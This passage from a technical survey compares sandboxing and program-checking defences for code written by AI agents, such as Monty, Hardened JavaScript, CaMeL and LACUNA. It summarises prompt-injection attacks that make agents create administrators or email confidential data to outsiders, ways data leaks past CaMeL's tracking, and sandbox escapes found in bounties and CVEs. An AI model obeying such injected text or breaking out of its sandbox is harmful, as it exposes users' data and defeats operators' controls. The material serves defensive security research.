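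A host can also share directories with Monty, whose `open` works only inside them. The host component opens each directory once and performs every file operation relative to it, and no step in resolving a path can lead outside. This leaves no interval in which an attacker could swap the path after a check, unlike Microsoft's fix for Semantic Kernel, which compares the final path with a permitted directory.

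Host objects need more care, as vm2 and Terrarium showed. Monty lets a program use a host object only if the host wraps it and lists the attributes and methods the program may use. These lists are empty by default. If a permitted method returns another host object, the call fails unless the host has also chosen a policy for that object. Forgetting to wrap an object therefore produces an error message rather than exposing the object.

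### A subset with eval in it

*Pydantic Monty* (Hopper, 2026) described the interpreter that February as having no `eval`, `exec` or `open`. Pydantic's *Built-in functions* now lists all three. Code run with `eval` stays in the same virtual machine, under the same time and memory limits, and has no more access to the host than the code that called it. Pydantic could therefore restore dynamic code generation without giving programs any new access, as follows from Miller's argument about interpreters. The change does add some code to the virtual machine, and that code could contain bugs.

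Monty also offers `getattr`, which reads any attribute by name. RestrictedPython has to guard this function, but in Monty the attributes lead only to other objects inside the virtual machine.

The language is still much smaller than Python. Pydantic's *The Python Subset* lists functions, decorators, simple classes and dataclasses among the supported features. Monty rejects some other features before a program starts, including metaclasses, which customise how Python creates classes (Pydantic, *Python language / parser*). Supported features should behave exactly like CPython 3.14, and Pydantic promises in *Limitations* to document every known difference. Matching CPython matters for an agent because its model was trained on ordinary Python and will write code that relies on familiar functions working as usual. Willison (2026), in *pydantic-monty investigation*, had Anthropic's Claude Code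 examine a May release and reported that unsupported features generally failed with clear errors. A model can often correct its program after such an error.

Monty sessions can read the system clock by default. Pydantic acknowledges that this lets a program measure elapsed time, and operators can freeze the clock. A timing attack would expose less than in Cloudflare's shared processes, because each Monty worker starts without the host's environment variables, which often contain secrets.

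### Speed

The reason to accept a subset is mostly speed. Pydantic's *Monty* compares it with other ways to run model-written Python on the basis of the company's own measurements:

| Sandbox | Starting a sandbox | Ten commands in it |
|---|---|---|
| Monty | 0.80 ms | 0.40 ms |
| WebAssembly (wasmtime) | 16 ms | 180 ms |
| Docker container | 195 ms | 700 ms |
| Remote sandboxing service | 1,500 ms | 400 ms |
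| Pyodide in Deno | 2,700 ms | 35 ms |

The comparison favours Monty in two ways. Monty's starting time is for a worker from an existing pool, while the others start from nothing. Monty also keeps its state between commands, whereas the tests of the others reran all earlier commands each time, so ten commands took 55 runs. An operator who kept a pool of containers with Python already running would see a smaller gap. Even so, a small interpreter probably has low enough overhead to use for a single tool call, and few operators would start a container for that.

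### Paying people to escape

In April 2026 Pydantic put Monty on a public server and offered $5,000 to anyone who could read a secret from it. Participants sent about 1.5 million requests. Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs got the secret in less than 48 hours by running his own code on the server.

In *Hack Monty*, Hewitt (2026) traces the escape to a combination of two bugs. Rust's compiler normally rules out memory errors, but programmers can mark sections of code as `unsafe` and take responsibility for their memory safety. Monty's developers had done this so that a program could read one Python object while changing another. The code was safe only if objects stayed in memory while in use. Monty's garbage collector, which frees objects that a program can no longer reach, did not count a list being sorted as in use, so it could free the list too early. An attacker could then put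 different data in its place.

Pydantic fixed the collector in version 0.0.16 and reviewed the other `unsafe` sections. Hewitt said he was confident that no memory errors remained, but acknowledged that the collector's design did not rule out the same kind of omission elsewhere. His confidence therefore depended on the quality of the review. He argued that without the `unsafe` code, the collector's bug would probably have caused only a crash.

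Participants also exposed a mistake in the host's code. Someone wrote to the server's simulated secret file, and others read the new contents and thought they had won. In Pydantic's announcement, the developer who wrote Monty's interface for simulated files admitted that it was so bad that even they had misused it. Pydantic paid a separate $300 for a weakness in the server's virtual file system.

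The second round began on 30 May with a $10,000 prize. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* mentions crashes and failures of resource limits, but nobody escaped. This is encouraging, although the prize was smaller than Google's reward for a flaw in V8, so skilled attackers may have spent their time elsewhere. Monty has also changed a great deal since then, and new code can contain memory errors. A third round, with a prize of up to $20,000, ran through August.

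Prefect, a software company that builds Monty into its tools and helped pay for the second round, pointed out in a statement in Colvin (2026), *Hack Monty 2*, that an escape from an embedded interpreter compromises the host. Pydantic has since moved Monty into separate worker processes for its Python and JavaScript users, so a crash kills the worker and not the agent. An attacker who escapes from a local worker can still use any files and network connections the worker's account permits, because the process is not an operating-system sandbox. Pydantic also reuses each worker for 1,000 sessions by default, so an attacker who compromises one could spy on later users. Operators whose users don't trust one another can set that number to one.

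### What each approach has to get right

Anyone who removes functions from CPython has to find every route to them, including routes through error messages, text formatting and features added in later versions. A missed route usually causes no visible problem until an attacker finds it. Developers of a new interpreter like Monty can leave out most of Python, and the only consequence is that some programs fail. They still have to make the interpreter handle memory correctly, and Kwan's attack showed how easy it is to make a mistake. But the code they need to audit is their own, and much of it is written in a language whose compiler catches such errors.

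The security of both approaches depends on the functions the host supplies. If an operator gives Monty a function that fetches any web address, every program it runs can reach the internet, however secure the interpreter is. In the calendar example, a hijacked model could request Bob's meetings instead of Alice's, and only a check inside `read_meetings` can stop it. Pydantic tells developers to treat the arguments to such functions as untrusted input. Bounty hunters attacking Pydantic's server could not test the functions that other companies write.

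Adding features to a filtered CPython requires allowing another module or attribute, and permitted modules were the escape route in smolagents. Adding features to Monty requires more interpreter code, as Pydantic wrote for classes and `eval`. That code may add bugs, but by design it adds no access. Users who need more than a larger language can also run Monty inside another sandbox. *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* (Willison, 2026) describes a working example, in which an attacker who corrupted Monty's memory would still have to escape WebAssembly's sandbox.

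A small interpreter can't run pandas, NumPy or the many other packages that contain compiled code, and data analysis often depends on them. Pydantic itself uses full CPython for such work. In its *Logfire sandboxes*, generated programs can install arbitrary packages. *Pool architecture*, the documentation for Pydantic's remote workers, warns that a worker running CPython has none of Monty's guarantees and relies on a container or virtual machine for isolation.

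## Hardened JavaScript and LavaMoat: keeping eval but withholding authority

Pydantic could add `eval` to Monty because code run through `eval` has no more access than the code that calls it. Hardened JavaScript applies the same idea in ordinary JavaScript engines. Programs keep `eval` and `Function`, but each starts with only the objects that the surrounding application gives it. LavaMoat, a set of tools from the cryptocurrency wallet maker MetaMask, builds on Hardened JavaScript to give each package in an application its own permissions.

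Hardened JavaScript is a proposal to the committee that standardises JavaScript. Developers can already use it through a *shim*, a library that adds a proposed feature to existing engines. According to the shim's documentation, *SES*, it continues the work of Caja, an earlier Google project.

### Creating a compartment

The application first calls `lockdown()`, which freezes JavaScript's built-in objects. Normally any code in a program can replace the functions of shared objects such as `Array` and `JSON`, as in the n8n flaw involving `JSON.stringify`. After `lockdown()`, that replacement would fail. `lockdown()` also keeps V8's more powerful error-reporting functions away from untrusted code, including one that Pillar Security's researchers had used to escape n8n's sandbox.

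Next, the application creates a *compartment*, which shares the frozen built-ins but has its own global object. This global object has no `fetch`, file functions or working clock. The application can add objects to it, but should first pass each one to `harden()`, which freezes the object and everything reachable through its properties. The application then evaluates the program inside the compartment.

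```javascript
import 'ses';
lockdown();

const calendar = harden({
  meetings: (person) => readCalendar(person),
});
const c = new Compartment({
  globals: { calendar },
  __options__: true,   // current versions need this
});

c.evaluate(`calendar.meetings("Alice")`);                     // Alice's meetings
c.evaluate(`globalThis.eval('calendar.meetings("Alice")')`);  // the same meetings
c.evaluate(`typeof fetch`);                                   // "undefined"
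c.evaluate(`globalThis.eval('typeof fetch')`);                // "undefined"
c.evaluate(`calendar.meetings.constructor('return 1')`);      // throws an error
```

The program gets the same results with `eval` as without it. Code that `eval` or `Function` creates in a compartment can access only that compartment's globals, so it can use the calendar but not the network. This comes close to satisfying Miller's loader isolation, which ordinary `eval` does not satisfy.

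The last call tries to reach `Function` through the `constructor` property of one of the application's functions, which is a way to escape Node's `vm` module. `lockdown()` replaces the shared `constructor` with a dummy that only throws an error, so an application can pass a function into a compartment without exposing its own globals.

AgentFront's enclave-vm instead combined a syntax filter with Node's `vm`. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25533* (2026) records that attackers could use references to host objects to bypass enclave-vm's block on the function constructor.

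The application still has to choose carefully which objects it gives the program. `harden()` stops a program from replacing the calendar's methods, but those methods can still change the underlying data, and the contents of a hardened `Map` can still be changed. A program can also call back into a host object while that object is halfway through an operation, because both run on the same stack. SES's developers recommend using promises, which let the host object finish first.

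### Compartments or a ban

Text can still become code inside a compartment. Suppose the program with the calendar also contains a hotel search that uses `eval`, like Semantic Kernel's. An attacker who controls the city name could run code that reads everyone's meetings. That code could not send the meeting details anywhere by itself, but it might return them in the search results. A ban on `eval` would keep the attacker's code from running at all.

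Banning `eval` does much less against a malicious package, because the package's code is already running. A compartment without file or network access stops such a package from stealing a key, whether or not it uses `eval`.

Web companies have argued both for disabling `eval` and for keeping it. A site can disable `eval` with a Content Security Policy, which restricts the scripts that browsers run on its pages. Dropbox explained in an older post that its policy still permitted `eval` and similar functions, which left the site open to injected scripts. Salesforce's *Stricter CSP Restrictions* says the company's stricter policy stopped disabling `eval` in summer 2018 because Locker Service, which isolates the components on a page, supported a secure version.

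An operator can also combine the two by replacing `eval` and the function constructors in one compartment with functions that throw errors. Removing `eval` from the whole process is harder, because SES uses the engine's original `eval` to build its isolated versions. Agoric, which develops SES and uses it for smart contracts, documents a mode that disables every evaluator, but the application then can't evaluate new programs in compartments. As with RestrictedPython, removing the built-in function also disables the mechanism for restricting code that uses it.

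Hardened JavaScript removes some capabilities too. Compartments have no clock by default, for much the same reason as Cloudflare's Workers. They also lack `Math.random()`, because two programs sharing a sequence of random numbers could use it to signal to each other. The SES developers claim that a program given no extra objects cannot measure time at any resolution. If a program needs a precise timer, they advise running only one untrusted program in the process. According to the project's website, that process should also hold no confidential information.

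Compartments do not limit running time or memory, so a program in an infinite loop stops everything else in the process. The protection also depends on the JavaScript engine and on all code that ran before `lockdown()`, since that code could have altered the built-in objects.

### A policy for each package

Cloudflare's Dynamic WorkerLoader gives all the libraries inside one Worker the same permissions. LavaMoat sets permissions separately for each package from npm, the main registry of JavaScript libraries. It runs each package in its own SES compartment and supplies a version of `require` that loads only the modules the package may use. A policy file lists each package's permissions, as in this sketch for an agent that reports the weather.

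```json
{
  "resources": {
    "weather-client": {
      "globals": { "fetch": true },
      "packages": { "date-format": true }
    }
  }
}
```

The weather client can make web requests and use the date-formatting package. That package has no entry of its own, so it gets no network or file access. A malicious release of it can return wrong dates but can't send the agent's API keys to a server.

Permissions can be narrow. OtterSec's *MetaMask Snaps* reproduces an entry that lets a messaging package read `location.origin`, which identifies the current website, but not the rest of the page's address. The package may import only two other packages. Permission to use `fetch` is much broader, because it lets a package contact any server unless something else restricts it.

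Developers usually generate these files by running the application once with the `--autopolicy` option. LavaMoat then scans the code of every direct and indirect dependency to find what each one uses. The developers inspect the resulting `policy.json` and put any changes in a separate override file. After an update, they can generate the policy again and compare it with the old one to spot unexpected changes, such as a date formatter that now needs network access.

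The scan cannot distinguish wanted access from unwanted access. If a package is already malicious, the first policy will list the access its attack needs. LavaMoat's *Reviewing Policy* therefore warns that the initial policy provides no security until someone reviews it. An operator who accepts every regenerated policy without reading it would get little protection from LavaMoat.

LavaMoat's *Using Policies* explains that a policy restricts an application's dependencies but not the application itself. An agent's harness would keep all its authority, so a prompt injection could still misuse the agent's ordinary tools. A separate LavaMoat tool blocks scripts that packages run during installation unless the application's developer allows them. LavaMoat's developers call these scripts the most popular route for malicious packages in recent years.

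Most of the documented uses of these designs are unrelated to AI. The Hardened JavaScript website lists Agoric's smart contracts, Moddable's embedded devices, and two uses at MetaMask: LavaMoat and a system for wallet plug-ins. The list, which may be incomplete, includes no agents or tool servers.

### Finding what a package can do

A reviewer also needs to know that LavaMoat's scan hasn't missed anything. If the scan misses a permission that a package needs, the package will usually fail, because LavaMoat blocks anything not in the policy. A missed permission is worse when a security team uses the scan to decide which packages to read, because malicious code may go unread.

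*Defensive Capability Analysis for JavaScript Libraries* (Xu and Møller, 2026) presents an analysis developed at Aarhus University that addresses this. The paper uses "capability" to mean a sensitive operation such as reading a file, sending data or turning text into code, so these are runtime capabilities, not object capabilities. The analysis tracks sensitive objects through a program as far as it can. When it can no longer track an object, it reports every operation the object makes possible.

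```javascript
const read = require("fs").readFile;
read("notes.txt", show);            // direct report: reads a file

settings.helper = require("fs");    // indirect report: any file operation
```

In the first case, the analysis can detect where the program calls the function. In the second, the program stores the whole file module in a property that other code may read later. The analysis warns where the module is stored, without searching for that code, so it can stay fast and still not miss a later use.

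The guarantee is that the analysis reports every sensitive operation a program performs, either where it happens or at an earlier point where the necessary object escaped. This holds only if the analysis supports all the syntax in the program and the program runs in a protected version of Node.js. The protected runtime blocks three features that would otherwise let a program get a sensitive object unnoticed:

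- creating code through the `constructor` property that functions inherit
- getting sensitive functions through `this` when a function call makes it refer to the global object
- adding methods to the objects from which sensitive objects inherit

Hardened JavaScript closes the same gaps with its dummy constructors, strict mode and frozen built-ins. Neither system needs to ban `eval`. Xu and Møller's analysis reports a call to `eval` but cannot predict what `eval` will do with text that arrives later. This is another argument for a ban, since a reviewer can analyse a program more fully if the program cannot create new code.

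Their data also gives a rough idea of how many packages a ban could affect. Of 5,685 popular packages, counted together with their dependencies, 649 (11%) turned fixed text into code, often just to find the global object. The analysis found that 450 (8%) turned changing text into code or compiled WebAssembly at run time. Some packages did both. A ban might not break all of them, because a package can contain such a call without ever running it, but many developers would notice.

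Xu and Møller checked a sample of 540 reports from their analysis and a simpler one that only matches syntax patterns. They estimated that 70.2% of their own analysis's reports were correct, compared with 42.4% of the simpler one's. Almost all the direct reports they checked were correct. Indirect reports were much less reliable for some operations, with only 10% correct for code execution, mainly because harmless programs often pass around the global object, which gives access to almost everything.

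The analysis finished within 20 seconds for 99% of packages and within two minutes for all of them. The protected runtime rejected tests in 67 of 3,682 repositories (1.8%), mostly because of testing and build tools. Xu and Møller do not measure how much the runtime slows an application, but rewriting source code caused some tests to time out.

Counting each package and dependency once, the analysis found no sensitive operations in 72.9%, so a reviewer could skip most of them. It also found such operations in 1,309 of 1,311 malicious packages, and the protected runtime blocked the other two. A report shows that a package uses sensitive operations, not that it is malicious. A useful package that reads files also gets a report, and someone still has to decide whether it should be reading them.

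The researchers also found malicious packages that appeared to work together. Two sent data by calling a function that they expected another package to have placed on the global object, so reviewing either alone would miss the network access. Fengari, a harmless package, illustrates the interpreter argument because it contains a Lua interpreter that gives Lua programs all of the sensitive operations.

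Xu and Møller give an example in which malicious code hides its instructions in data that it passes to a popular library for rebuilding saved objects. The library looks up the requested type on the global object and can call `Function` as a result. GPT-5.2 judged the code harmless, though the researchers acknowledge that a better model or repeated attempts might have caught it. In LavaMoat, the library would find only its own compartment's `Function`, so any code created with it should get no more access than the library's policy allows.

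### Holes in the compartments

In mid-2021, three engineers spent four weeks reviewing SES and found no previously unknown vulnerabilities. That July, a collaborative bug hunt led by MetaMask found no critical flaws. Two years later, OSV's *CVE-2023-39532* (2023) recorded a critical flaw, with a severity score of 9.8, that let a program escape a compartment that the application had given no objects.

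The flaw involved dynamic `import`, which loads a module while a program runs. Although it looks like a function call, `import` is part of JavaScript's syntax, so SES could not replace it with a safer function in the compartment's global object. Instead, SES searched the program's text for the expression and blocked it. Wiz's *CVE-2023-39532* traces the flaw to this search, which missed one place where the expression could appear. n8n's checker had failed in the same way, though SES relied on this kind of filter for far less of the language.

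The damage depended on what the host could load. In Node.js, the attacker could supply a module as text and run arbitrary code outside the compartment. On a website, a strict Content Security Policy would probably limit the attacker to modules already in the application. On Moddable's XS engine, an operator could remove the threat by building a version without run-time module loading. Removing the loader helped here even though the attacker's program was already running, because the loader gave new code more authority than that program had. The developers also released patched versions for six release lines.

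OSV's *CVE-2025-32792* (2025) describes a different mistake. SES gave each compartment a new global object, but JavaScript stores some of a web page's top-level variables outside that object, and SES did not hide them. Untrusted code could therefore read any secret a page kept in these variables, even if the page never passed it to the compartment. Version 1.12.0 fixed the flaw, which affected all earlier versions.

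Both flaws gave programs access that nobody had granted, so a correct list of objects would not have prevented them. Installing updates therefore matters even for a design that does not rely on recognising harmful programs. The SES developers recommend combining compartments with coarser boundaries such as separate processes.

### Native programs outside Deno's permissions

The Deno runtime sets permissions for a whole application instead of for each package. JavaScript code gets no access to files or the network unless the operator grants it with a flag. Pydantic used Deno's permissions in its AI tool server, mcp-run-python, but set them too broadly.

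Deno's permissions also apply only to JavaScript. Many packages query databases or convert images with *native code*, which is usually written in C or C++ and compiled for the processor. Deno can start this code as a separate program, with the `allow-run` permission, or load it into its own process as a shared library, with `allow-ffi`. In both cases the native code makes requests directly to the operating system, so Deno cannot check them.

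Suppose an agent has a tool that converts images with a native program. The operator permits Deno to start the converter but gives the JavaScript no access to private files. If a malicious image exploits a flaw in the converter, the attacker can still read every file that the user's account can read. Neither a ban on `eval` nor a compartment helps, because the attack runs no JavaScript. For the same reason, a LavaMoat policy that lets a package load native code grants much more authority than it appears to.

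*NatiSand* (Abbadini, Facchinetti and colleagues, 2023) identified 32 high-severity flaws in native code used by popular packages with a combined 2.6 million downloads a week. It modifies Deno to let developers specify which files, network connections and channels to other programs each native program or library may use. The Linux kernel enforces these rules even if an attacker has taken over the native code.

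NatiSand combines three Linux features: Landlock, seccomp and eBPF. Landlock lets a thread give up access to files, and any process it later starts inherits the restriction and can only tighten it. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. It can detect an attempt to open a file but can't safely check which file, because the program could change the name in memory after the check. eBPF runs small, verified programs inside the kernel, including at the points where the kernel makes security decisions. Loading these programs requires special privileges, so an operator may need an administrator's help.

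Abbadini and colleagues reproduced several published vulnerabilities and showed that NatiSand mitigated them. NatiSand requires no changes to existing packages, and they report that it performs substantially better than general-purpose sandboxes. Their related system, Cage4Deno, covers the separate programs that Deno starts, while NatiSand also covers shared libraries. Those libraries are harder to contain than separate programs because they share memory with Deno, and NatiSand's rules do not cover that memory. A compromised library could still read a key held there, although the rules could stop it from sending the key over the network.

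## CaMeL and LACUNA: checking the program an agent writes

Compartments, isolates and NatiSand's rules limit which functions and resources a program can reach, but not how it uses the ones its operator allows. A permitted mail function can send a permitted file to the wrong person. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain that a sandbox misses this kind of leak because reading the file and using the network are both allowed, and the harm comes from data passing between the two. The research systems CaMeL and LACUNA address this by checking the programs that agents write.

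### Attacks that stay inside the sandbox

In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) tested such misuse on two kinds of agent. The first called MCP tools one at a time, and the second wrote programs that called several tools, as in Cloudflare's Code Mode. Both used a tool server for a database of people and the doors they could open. The server's functions could query the database, add users and grant access to doors. The researchers tried four attacks, each time changing only the part of the server that the attacker would control.

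| What the attacker controlled | What the agent did | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| a file the agent read while looking for tools | searched for every door except the one the user asked about | both |
| a tool's description | followed a procedure that always failed, and kept retrying | both |
| a value returned by a tool | listed the doors of the wrong person | program-writing only |
| the text of an error message | created an administrator and gave it access to the doors | program-writing only |

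None of these attacks required breaking out of the sandbox. The results were similar with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although Felendler and colleagues give no success rates. They argue that agents that write programs are more exposed because, when a program fails, the error message goes back to the model, which then writes a new program. This explanation is plausible for the fourth attack but less so for the third, because an agent that calls tools one at a time can also receive a false value.

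Their defences combined a sandbox, checks on the generated code, and a second language model that looked for instructions in tool descriptions and results. The combination blocked all four attacks, but Felendler and colleagues did not test it against attackers who knew about it.

### How CaMeL sends an email

Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison, who explains both designs in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). His proposal divides the agent's work between two models. A *privileged model* reads the user's request and decides which tools to use. A *quarantined model* reads untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, but has no tools.

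Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's title are in the meeting notes. In CaMeL, the privileged model turns this request into a program, which might look like this:

```python
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
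document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The privileged model writes the whole program without seeing the notes. If the notes contain an attacker's instruction to forward the user's mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it. That model can answer the two questions but cannot add a step to the program.

The CaMeL paper identifies a flaw in Willison's original design. The attacker's text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the program would then send the document to the attacker.

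CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter for a restricted version of Python. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so `address` is labeled as coming from the notes. The CaMeL paper calls these labels capabilities, but they are not object capabilities, because holding one doesn't give a program access to anything.

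The interpreter consults a policy before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on an extension of CaMeL, describes a policy as a Python function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. A policy for `send_email` could require that the recipient be one of the document's permitted readers. It would allow an email to Bob but not to the attacker. CaMeL can also ask the user about an unfamiliar address.

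The attacker can still influence choices that the policy permits. For example, a false title in the notes could make the agent send Bob a different document that he is also allowed to read.

CaMeL also trusts its tools' descriptions, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out. The privileged model needs these descriptions to write its program, so a malicious tool server could still mislead it with a false one, as in the second attack on the door database. CaMeL's separation works best when the tools can be trusted and only the data they return is suspect.

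### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark that places prompt injections in tool results while an agent works on office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. CaMeL's developers wrote that their system "effectively solves" it. The attack results support this. Only one attack succeeded in 1,898 trials across Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, according to figures from the CaMeL paper reproduced in *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). But the agent often failed to complete its tasks. With Gemini, CaMeL completed only 1.4% of the travel tasks, compared with 74.3% with o4-mini.

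Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens an empty file can decide to look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. The model also has to know the format of each tool's results in advance, so developers need to describe those formats in the tool descriptions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents solve together. Running every agent under CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Better models seem to plan further ahead, so the drop may continue to shrink.

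These tests used no security policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on policy checks halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completes. Without policies, CaMeL still stops planted text from adding steps to the program, but it doesn't stop the document from going to the attacker's address.

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that somebody has to write and maintain these policies. If they are too strict, users will see so many approval requests that they may start accepting them without reading. Willison is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, because he struggles with them himself after two decades working on application security.

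### Gaps in the tracking

Garby and colleagues found two ways for secret information to get past CaMeL's labels. The first involves code that does not run. Suppose a program sets a flag to true, then changes it to false if a bank balance is below some limit. CaMeL labels the flag as derived from the balance if the change happens, but otherwise the flag keeps its old label, even though its value reveals that the balance is at or above the limit. The program could then send an email that depends on the flag, and the flag's label would not cause the policy to block it.

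The second leak comes from CaMeL's retries after a failure. The retry loop is ordinary Python outside the interpreter, so nothing labels the information it receives. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Both leaks require code in the program that helps leak the information. An attacker who can only plant text in an email does not write the program, so these leaks matter more if the user's request is hostile or the privileged model misbehaves.

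To avoid such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and gave a machine-checked proof that secret data cannot affect what an outsider observes, except through whether a program finishes. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the researchers placed a malicious instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents handled it as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so it also emailed the applicants'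 details to an outsider.

Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each message between agents two parts: instructions that the receiving model reads, and data that it can pass to tools without reading. The interpreter blocks the call if the instructions depend on anything a tool returned. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

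The 12.9% comes mainly from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as immunity, because in a large public competition, attackers who adapted their text had some success against every leading model.

### LACUNA's typed gaps

LACUNA, from the Swiss university EPFL, checks generated code before it runs. The developer writes an ordinary program in Scala, a language whose compiler determines the type of every value, and leaves gaps for a model to fill. In this example, adapted from one by Zhao and colleagues, the gap needs a whole number.

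```scala
var seats = 20
val left: Int = agent("book two seats and return how many remain")

// The model writes:
//   seats = seats - 2
//   s"$seats seats remain"
```

When the program reaches the gap, LACUNA sends the model the task, the expected type and the surrounding code. Here the model's last line produces text instead of a number. The compiler rejects both lines, so `seats` is still 20. The model receives the compiler's error message and can try again. Running the same code with Python's `exec` would have changed `seats` before anyone noticed the mistake.

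This design depends on dynamic code generation. Zhao and colleagues had to add an `eval` function to the Scala compiler. The function inserts the model's text into a copy of the surrounding code, recompiles the result, and loads the new code only if it passes. As with RestrictedPython and SES, an operator who removed `eval` would also remove the check.

The compiler can also check what access the code has. An experimental Scala feature called *capture checking* records in a function's type which object capabilities the function can use. The generated code can use only those available at the gap it fills. Suppose a developer provides an object for reading files within one block of the program. Generated code in that block may read a file, but the compiler will reject it if it returns a function that could read more files later.

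LACUNA keeps confidential data in a wrapper from TACIT, an earlier system by Odersky and colleagues. Code can change the wrapped data only with a function that holds no object capabilities, so the function cannot print the data, save it or send it anywhere. The result stays wrapped. For example, the function can call a trusted model on the user's own computer to summarise a contract without exposing the text to the cloud model that wrote the code.

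These guarantees require Scala's *safe mode*, which forbids generated code from starting other programs or looking up functions by name at run time, because either would let the code act without holding the necessary object. Removing these capabilities supports a finer check, as it does in other object-capability languages.

LACUNA protects the email to Bob less directly than CaMeL does. If the model reads the notes before it writes the code, the attacker's text can influence that code. The compiler checks only that an address is text, so it accepts the attacker's address as well as Bob's. The developer has to prevent this by wrapping the document or providing a mail function that can send only to approved people.

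### LACUNA's experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested the compiler on about 400 pieces of code, some valid and some with mistakes that agents often make, and it handled all of them correctly. They also tested LACUNA on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated code, and the agent answered 27.1% of the questions correctly. They conclude that the checks did not reduce accuracy, but they report no comparison with an agent that lacked them.

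They did make such a comparison on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. LACUNA solved 76.0% of the 392 tasks, while the same model solved 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. A loss of 14 percentage points would matter to most operators, though Zhao and colleagues describe these results as "on par". With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the compiler refused 89% of the code for the telecom tasks.

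Type checking alone may not explain the loss. In TACIT, the model also writes Scala that the compiler checks, but it works in an ordinary agent loop. Odersky and colleagues found that this setup improved results on two parts of τ²-bench by 0.8 to 3.7 points, although they used different models.

Odersky and colleagues also tested directly whether TACIT's wrapper prevents data leaks. They gave two models access to a project containing secret files and ran 131 attacks on each. Some attacks were prompt injections, while in others the user asked for the secrets outright or posed as an administrator. No secret leaked when the files were wrapped. Without the wrapper, MiniMax M2.5 revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 trials where the request itself was malicious.

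Zhao and colleagues also compared all three systems on AgentDojo. Combining their figures for the four groups of tasks gives these totals:

| System | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks completed, o4-mini | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 45.3% | 76.1% | 1 of 1,898 |
| TACIT | 52.4% | 55.5% | 1 of 1,898 |
| LACUNA | 56.9% | 58.8% | 8 of 1,898 |

The CaMeL results come from its developers' own paper, so differences in setup may explain some of the gaps. LACUNA's eight failures are still consistent with its design, since a hijacked model can misuse any function the developer made available.

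### Compared with a runtime ban

| | Time of the check | What it checks | Who writes the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime ban | when code tries to use the removed function | whether the runtime offers that function | the operator, once for all programs |
| CaMeL | before each tool call | the call, its arguments and where they came from | the developer or user, for each tool |
| LACUNA | before each piece of generated code runs | names, types and object capabilities | the developer, for each gap |

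A ban on `eval` would not stop the email to Bob, because the program uses only ordinary tools. A ban on sending email would protect the document, but the user would have to send it by hand. CaMeL and LACUNA can allow the email under narrower conditions, but whoever sets those conditions has more work to do.

The advantage of CaMeL's later check is that the interpreter has the actual address by then, but the program may already have acted. If it tries to send ten emails and the policy blocks the sixth, the first five have already been sent.

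LACUNA avoids this for any piece of code the compiler rejects. Code that passes can still stop halfway, for instance if a mail server fails. Generated code can also contain further gaps, which the compiler checks only when the program reaches them. The outer code may already have sent an email when the compiler rejects the inner code, so the all-or-nothing guarantee covers each piece of code but not the whole task.

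The operator of a runtime ban needs to know little about the agent's work, whereas whoever writes a CaMeL policy has to specify who may receive which data. In LACUNA, the developer spreads the policy through the program, in the objects and types provided at each gap. TACIT gives some idea of the effort. Its reusable part is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and Odersky and colleagues wrote a few hundred more for each of two customer-service domains. They suggest that agents could help write this code from existing tool descriptions, with people reviewing it before use, as with LavaMoat's generated policies.

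## AgentBound and related systems: permissions for each tool

CaMeL and LACUNA check the programs that a model writes, but not the code inside the tools those programs call. A weather tool could read the user's password files while fetching a forecast, then return only the forecast to the model. A local tool server normally has all the rights of the user's account, so the operating system would not block the read.

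Several research systems therefore restrict the tools themselves. The simplest gives each tool server a fixed set of permissions. Others change the permissions between calls or withdraw them when part of a task is finished.

### A manifest for each tool server

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) borrow an idea from Android phones, where every app lists the permissions it needs. Each MCP server has a similar list, called a *manifest*, chosen from a fixed set of runtime capabilities such as reading files, starting programs or recording sound. This sketch shows what a weather server might declare.

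```json
{
  "description": "Fetches weather forecasts from an online service",
  "capabilities": [
    "mcp.ac.network.client",
    "mcp.ac.system.env.read"
  ]
}
```

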